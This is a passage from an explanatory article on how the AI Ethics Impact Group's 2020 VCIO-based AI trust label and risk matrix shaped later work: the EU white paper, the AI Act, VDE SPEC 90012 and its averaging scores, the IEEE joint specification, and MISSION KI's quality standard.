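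A regulator could connect the classes to the label by setting minimum grades. It could require systems in class 2 to get at least a B for every value, or set different minimums for medicine and transport. The system with one G in the earlier example would then fail under the strict rule but might pass under the averaging rule, so the choice of rule could decide whether a company may sell its product. Any system that met the minimum of B would also need an independent assessment, because manufacturers could not declare that grade themselves. The group suggested no minimum grades for classes 1 and 3.

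### The Commission's white paper and the AI Act

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published six weeks before the group's report, had only two levels of risk. A law firm's summary, Hunton's *European Commission Publishes Plans for Regulation of AI*, explains that mandatory rules would apply to high-risk systems, and operators of other systems could follow them voluntarily in return for a label. To count as high-risk, a system normally had to be in a sector such as healthcare, transport or energy and also have a use likely to cause significant risks. Some uses, such as intrusive surveillance, could count as high-risk without meeting both conditions.

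The AI Ethics Impact Group called this division an oversimplification. It proposed four or five levels and a few criteria that would apply in every sector. It also feared that the voluntary label would become a quality mark that a product either has or lacks.

Other institutes also criticised the two levels. IIEA's *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper*, from a think tank in Dublin, argued that many risks would escape the new rules while other applications might face too many. cep's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from a German think tank, welcomed the limit on mandatory rules but found the definition of "high-risk" too vague for legal certainty. Five classes would help with the IIEA's objection but could worsen the legal uncertainty that concerned cep, because regulators would have to draw four boundaries instead of one, and the AI Ethics Impact Group did not define any of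 them precisely.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is closer to the matrix than the white paper was. People usually describe it as having four levels: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models. Like the matrix, it has a ban at the top and few or no duties at the bottom. This resemblance isn't evidence that the matrix influenced the Act, even though Hallensleben had been in contact with the Commission's staff.

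The Act lists high-risk uses by area, whereas the risk matrix places uses on two axes. The Act's list includes both systems that target job advertisements and systems meant to influence how people vote, which Krafft and Zweig would have put in different classes with different duties. The Act bans some forms of social scoring but exempts purely military systems, so it leaves out the autonomous weapons that were the group's example for class 4. It also has no letter grades to show buyers how far a high-risk system exceeds the legal requirements it must meet.

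## What standards bodies and researchers did with the proposal

The AI Ethics Impact Group wanted European standards committees to refine its tables. Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE, who led the group's project, was already active in standards work. He convened SEG 10, a group on the ethics of AI at the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and helped lead the AI focus group that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC launched in 2019. He later chaired their joint AI committee, JTC 21. *Operationalising Trust* (Hallensleben, 2023) also lists his roles at the OECD and UNESCO, and on the steering group of Germany's AI standardisation roadmap.

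### Shared people and adopted ideas

Hallensleben's place on a committee does not show that the committee took anything from the 2020 report. The CEN-CENELEC focus group finished its own roadmap in September 2020, five months after the report. The *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023), a comparison by the EU-funded project Adra-e, classed that roadmap as the only "rating framework" among the initiatives it listed. The focus group may therefore also have been interested in grading AI, but the classification does not show where it got the idea. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2021), Bezombes, the focus group's co-chair, wrote that European standards would mostly be based on those from the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC. This left little room for a German model without international backing.

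According to DIN's *First edition of the German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence*, about 300 experts worked on the roadmap for a year and handed it to the federal government on 30 November 2020. It covered seven topics and made five main recommendations. The roadmap and the 2020 report had a steering-group member in common, but that is not enough to show that the 300 experts adopted the VCIO model.

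The outcome at the IEC is clearer, because its management board recorded what it rejected. *Ethics in Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2019), a call for participants issued by the American standards institute ANSI, described SEG 10's task as identifying ethical issues in the IEC's work and writing guidelines for its committees. It invited philosophers and social scientists as well as engineers. SEG 10 later recommended a standard for ethical risk assessment to complement the existing safety standards, a way to describe the environmental sustainability of AI systems, and a permanent advisory committee on ethics.

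IEC's *Decisions taken at SMB meeting 171* (2021) records that the board did not approve the risk assessment standard. It passed the sustainability proposal to other committees and asked SEG 10 to explain what it meant by "digital sovereignty". It also wanted the advisory committee to cover more than AI. SEG 10 revised the plan, but three months later the board rejected the revision and disbanded the group, according to IEC's *Decisions taken at SMB meeting 172* (2021). The proposals resembled parts of the 2020 report, but neither set of decisions mentions the VCIO model or the label.

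In March 2022, CEN-CENELEC (2022) still described JTC 21 as supporting the activities of SEG 10, apparently unaware that the IEC had disbanded the group five months earlier.

### VDE SPEC 90012

VDE had more success with a document it could publish itself, VDE SPEC 90012, which appeared on 25 April 2022. It turned the group's unfinished tables into a complete set of graded questions. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) lists Christoph Peylo of Bosch and Dirk Slama of the Digital Trust Forum as the specification's initiators and Hallensleben as project lead.

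Another 17 experts took part. Ten worked for companies: four for BASF, three for Siemens, two for SAP and one for the testing company TÜV Süd. Seven of the 2020 report's authors were involved, namely Hallensleben, Hauschke, Hubig, Hagendorff, Paul Grünke, Wulf Loh and Michael Puntschuh. Nobody represented the Bertelsmann Stiftung or the Kaiserslautern laboratory that had supplied the risk matrix, and the list includes no consumer association or trade union.

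The original group had included no vendors of AI systems, so the companies filled a gap when they joined. But this also let firms that might later want good grades help decide what a good grade required. The rules for a VDE SPEC allow this, since a consortium can develop the document without involving everyone with an interest in it. This consortium also published no draft before the final version. The result is not a national standard, and the process fell short of the long negotiations with everyone involved that the group had expected in 2020.

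The consortium shifted the group's focus from ethics to trust. It reprinted the group's explanation of the VCIO model in quotation marks but changed "ethical concern" to "trustworthiness concern". Trust is an easier word to put on a product, but it covers less than ethics, because a buyer can trust a surveillance system to work as described and still object to its purpose.

There are now five values because ecological questions became one of the three criteria for "fairness", which replaced "justice". The consortium left out the risk classes and set no minimum grades, though companies, users and governments can set their own. It wanted the grades to help vendors demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act and stand out in the market. However, it took its definition of an AI system from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, and legislators changed that definition before they adopted the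 Act.

### What changed in the questions

Privacy and reliability, which were described only in prose in 2020, now have questions and ranked answers. Transparency still has 12 questions, but some of the odder ones are gone. A model no longer loses marks for being new. For the best answer on the origin of data, a developer needs a structured datasheet that records who collected the data and how they collected and handled it.

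The explainability question has seven possible answers, one for each letter. A system gets an A if people can follow its whole logic, a B if they can follow the reasons for a particular output, and a G if there is no known way to interpret it. Krafft and Zweig would have kept a system with a G out of their class 3. Under the specification, the G is a grade on one question and has no consequence unless someone sets a minimum.

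The consortium was more cautious about openness than the 2020 proposal, in which the best answer to who can see information about the data and the model was "everyone". The specification keeps that answer for documentation and for the names of the data attributes a system uses. For the system and its data sets, the best answer is access for operators, authorities and intermediaries such as researchers, watchdogs and courts. They may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but it must not stop them from analysing the data fully or publishing their conclusions. This seems a reasonable compromise, since some data sets, such as medical records, should not be open to everyone.

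Accountability lost more, because the specification dropped the 2020 table's questions about money or insurance to compensate people. Its "corporate/institutional liability" criterion has only two questions, about whether people can give feedback and obtain information, and how easily. A company could get an A for liability without being able to pay anyone. The change does make it easier to grade a product before it has a customer, which was difficult with the 2020 table.

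### Averages instead of minimum requirements

The consortium departed most from the 2020 report in its scoring. The group had recommended the minimum-requirements rule, but the consortium chose the averaging rule, with some exceptions.

Each answer has a score from 0 (A) to 6 (G). An assessor averages the scores of a criterion's indicators, rounds the result to a whole number and turns it back into a letter. The assessor then does the same with the criteria to get a grade for the value. All criteria count equally, however many indicators they have.

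Two kinds of indicator can override the average for a criterion:

- A **negative anchor** is a necessary condition. If it gets a G, the whole criterion gets a G. With any better grade it counts like an ordinary indicator.
- A **positive anchor** is a sufficient condition. If it gets an A, the whole criterion gets an A, unless a negative anchor has already failed. For example, if a developer can justify that a data set contains no personal data, the criterion for protecting personal data gets an A.

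The assessor can skip questions that do not apply, such as those about human operators taking over when the system has no human operators. If a product contains several data sets or models with different answers to a question, the worst answer counts. Suppliers can have their components graded separately, so the company assembling the product does not have to check them again.

In the earlier example, the first of three criteria had indicators rated A, A, A and G, and the other two had all A's. Under the specification, the first criterion scores (0 + 0 + 0 + 6) / 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2, a C. The value scores (2 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.67, which rounds to 1, a B. If the indicator with the G is a negative anchor, the first criterion gets a G, but the value scores (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2, only a C.

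| Rule | First criterion | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements, strictest form (2020) | G | G |
| Averaging (2020) | Between B and C | Between A and B |
| VDE SPEC 90012, no anchor | C | B |
| VDE SPEC 90012, negative anchor | G | C |

Negative anchors preserve some of the group's idea that certain failures should be decisive, but they apply only within a criterion, so good results on other criteria can always partly offset a failure. This matters most for fairness, whose three criteria are fairness during development, working and supply chain conditions, and ecological development. A system with a G for the first and A's for the other two would get a C for fairness. A shopper who saw that C could not tell that the developers had done nothing to prevent discrimination, and that decent working conditions and low energy use had raised the grade.

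Transparency has a similar problem. The question about the origin of the data is not an anchor, so a developer who recorded nothing about it but got A's for everything else would get a D for that criterion and a B for transparency. One of the three privacy criteria depends only on the answer to one question, whether the organisation complies with the EU's data protection law. An organisation that complies gets an A for that criterion, so its privacy grade cannot fall below E, even if it gets a G for the other two.

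Averaging has advantages too. It rewards vendors for improving beyond the minimum, and one trivial weakness no longer ruins a grade. The consortium could have kept these advantages and still reduced the drawbacks, for example by capping a value's grade when one of its criteria gets a G.

The rounding rule also needs clarifying. Hauschke and Hildebrandt tell assessors to round "to the next integer", which could mean the nearest one or the next one up. Their written example, in which 0.5 becomes 1, fits both readings. But an average of 0.25 would be an A if rounded to the nearest integer and a B if rounded up.

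### France, the IEEE and MISSION KI

VDE then looked for partners abroad. In 2022 it made an agreement with Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI. In November 2024 the IEEE Standards Association (2024), part of the US-based engineering organisation IEEE, announced a joint specification with VDE, Positive AI (a French initiative) and IRT SystemX (the institute that coordinates Confiance.ai). The specification combines VDE SPEC 90012 with Positive AI's framework and the IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd.

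The partners kept grades instead of a single pass or fail and called the specification a foundation for an "AI Trust label". They gave the specification to an IEEE working group, P8000, to turn into a standard. The label did not exist yet, and in their announcement the partners invited others to help develop it. The 167 authorised assessors mentioned in the announcement belong to CertifAIEd.

The most developed descendant of the VCIO model came from MISSION KI, a government-funded initiative in Germany that ran from May 2023 to December 2025. VDE's *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023) announced plans for a voluntary test seal. Two years later, VDE and its partners (PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS) presented a quality standard and an online testing portal. VDE's *Verifiable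 AI quality* (2025) describes the standard as support for start-ups and smaller companies whose systems fall below the AI Act's high-risk threshold.

The MISSION KI standard adopted ideas from the 2020 report as well as having people in common with it. *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, confirms that the standard uses values, criteria, indicators and observables, and lists VDE SPEC 90012 among the standard's three main sources. The other two are test catalogues from Fraunhofer IAIS and Germany's federal office for information security. The IEEE said that MISSION KI had also used the joint specification, which is not among those three.

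A company first describes its system and what it is for. It then works out whether that use requires high, moderate or low protection under each heading. For software that distributes electricity, non-discrimination matters little, but operators and regulators have to be able to understand its decisions. Reliability matters for every system. The company then answers the questions with grades from A to D and collects evidence to support the grades. Each criterion has to reach the grade required for its level of protection, so a high need requires an A.

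This brings back two ideas that VDE SPEC 90012 had dropped. What a system has to achieve depends on how it is used, as in the risk matrix, and a good result on one criterion cannot make up for a bad one on another. The system in the earlier example would fail if it had a high protection need on its weak criterion.

In other respects MISSION KI moved further from the 2020 report. The overall result is a pass or a fail, which the group had wanted to avoid. Companies can assess themselves, and outside validation is optional even for an A, whereas the group had suggested independent assessment for grades A to D. The standard also covers only systems below the high-risk threshold, while the group had expected most systems to need no rating and wanted the strictest checks for the most dangerous uses. But MISSION KI deals better with changes after the assessment, because a result applies to one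 version of a system and lapses if its purpose or conditions change significantly.

The list of values changed at each stage:

| 2020 report | VDE SPEC 90012 (2022) | Joint specification (2024) | MISSION KI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency |
| Accountability | Accountability | Not a separate principle | Not a separate value |
| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Data quality, protection and governance |
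| Justice | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Non-discrimination |
| Reliability | Reliability | Technical robustness and safety | Reliability; AI-specific cybersecurity |
| Environmental sustainability | A criterion under fairness | Social and environmental well-being | Absent |
| Not a separate value | Human oversight, a criterion under accountability | Human agency and oversight | Human oversight and control |

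The later lists follow the headings of the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose guidelines also influenced the AI Act. This makes the results more useful to companies preparing for the law. But MISSION KI's headings have no obvious place for the questions about workers who label data, which the AI Ethics Impact Group deliberately put under justice.

### Uptake by 2026

VDE SPEC 90012 remains voluntary and is not one of the European standards that support the AI Act. Those standards were late. In February 2026 DIN published a draft of one of them, on quality management for providers of AI systems.

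VDE still offers version 1.0 of the specification. Its page for companies, *When Does Artificial Intelligence Earn Trust?*, presents the specification alongside MISSION KI's newer standard and a separate seal from an auditing organisation, AIQ. The page names no product that carries the AI Trust Label. VDE also sells companies an evaluation against MISSION KI's standard, described in *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The OECD catalogue's entry for that standard had no use cases, and the OECD does not vet or endorse the tools it lists.

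Adra-e made the most direct comparison with rival schemes. Its author, Fatemeh Ahmadi Zeleti of the University of Galway, checked how far 11 labels and certificates covered the draft AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. VDE's label did fairly well. It was one of the two strongest on record keeping and monitoring, one of four that covered human oversight, and one of four that matched several requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

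These results are hard to apply to either version of the label. The review lists the six values of 2020, including justice and environmental sustainability, but also describes the label as independent of risk, as in the 2022 specification. Ahmadi Zeleti meant to shortlist only schemes already in use, yet classed VDE's as "proposed (conceptual)". She also judged VDE's label using a framework she had tested on it. More generally, she found that none of the schemes had a clear structure for audits.

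There is little published criticism of the specification. Martin and two colleagues examined its scoring closely when they developed the VPCIO model, but one of them, Hillerbrand, had also worked on the 2020 report, so their criticism came partly from within the original group.
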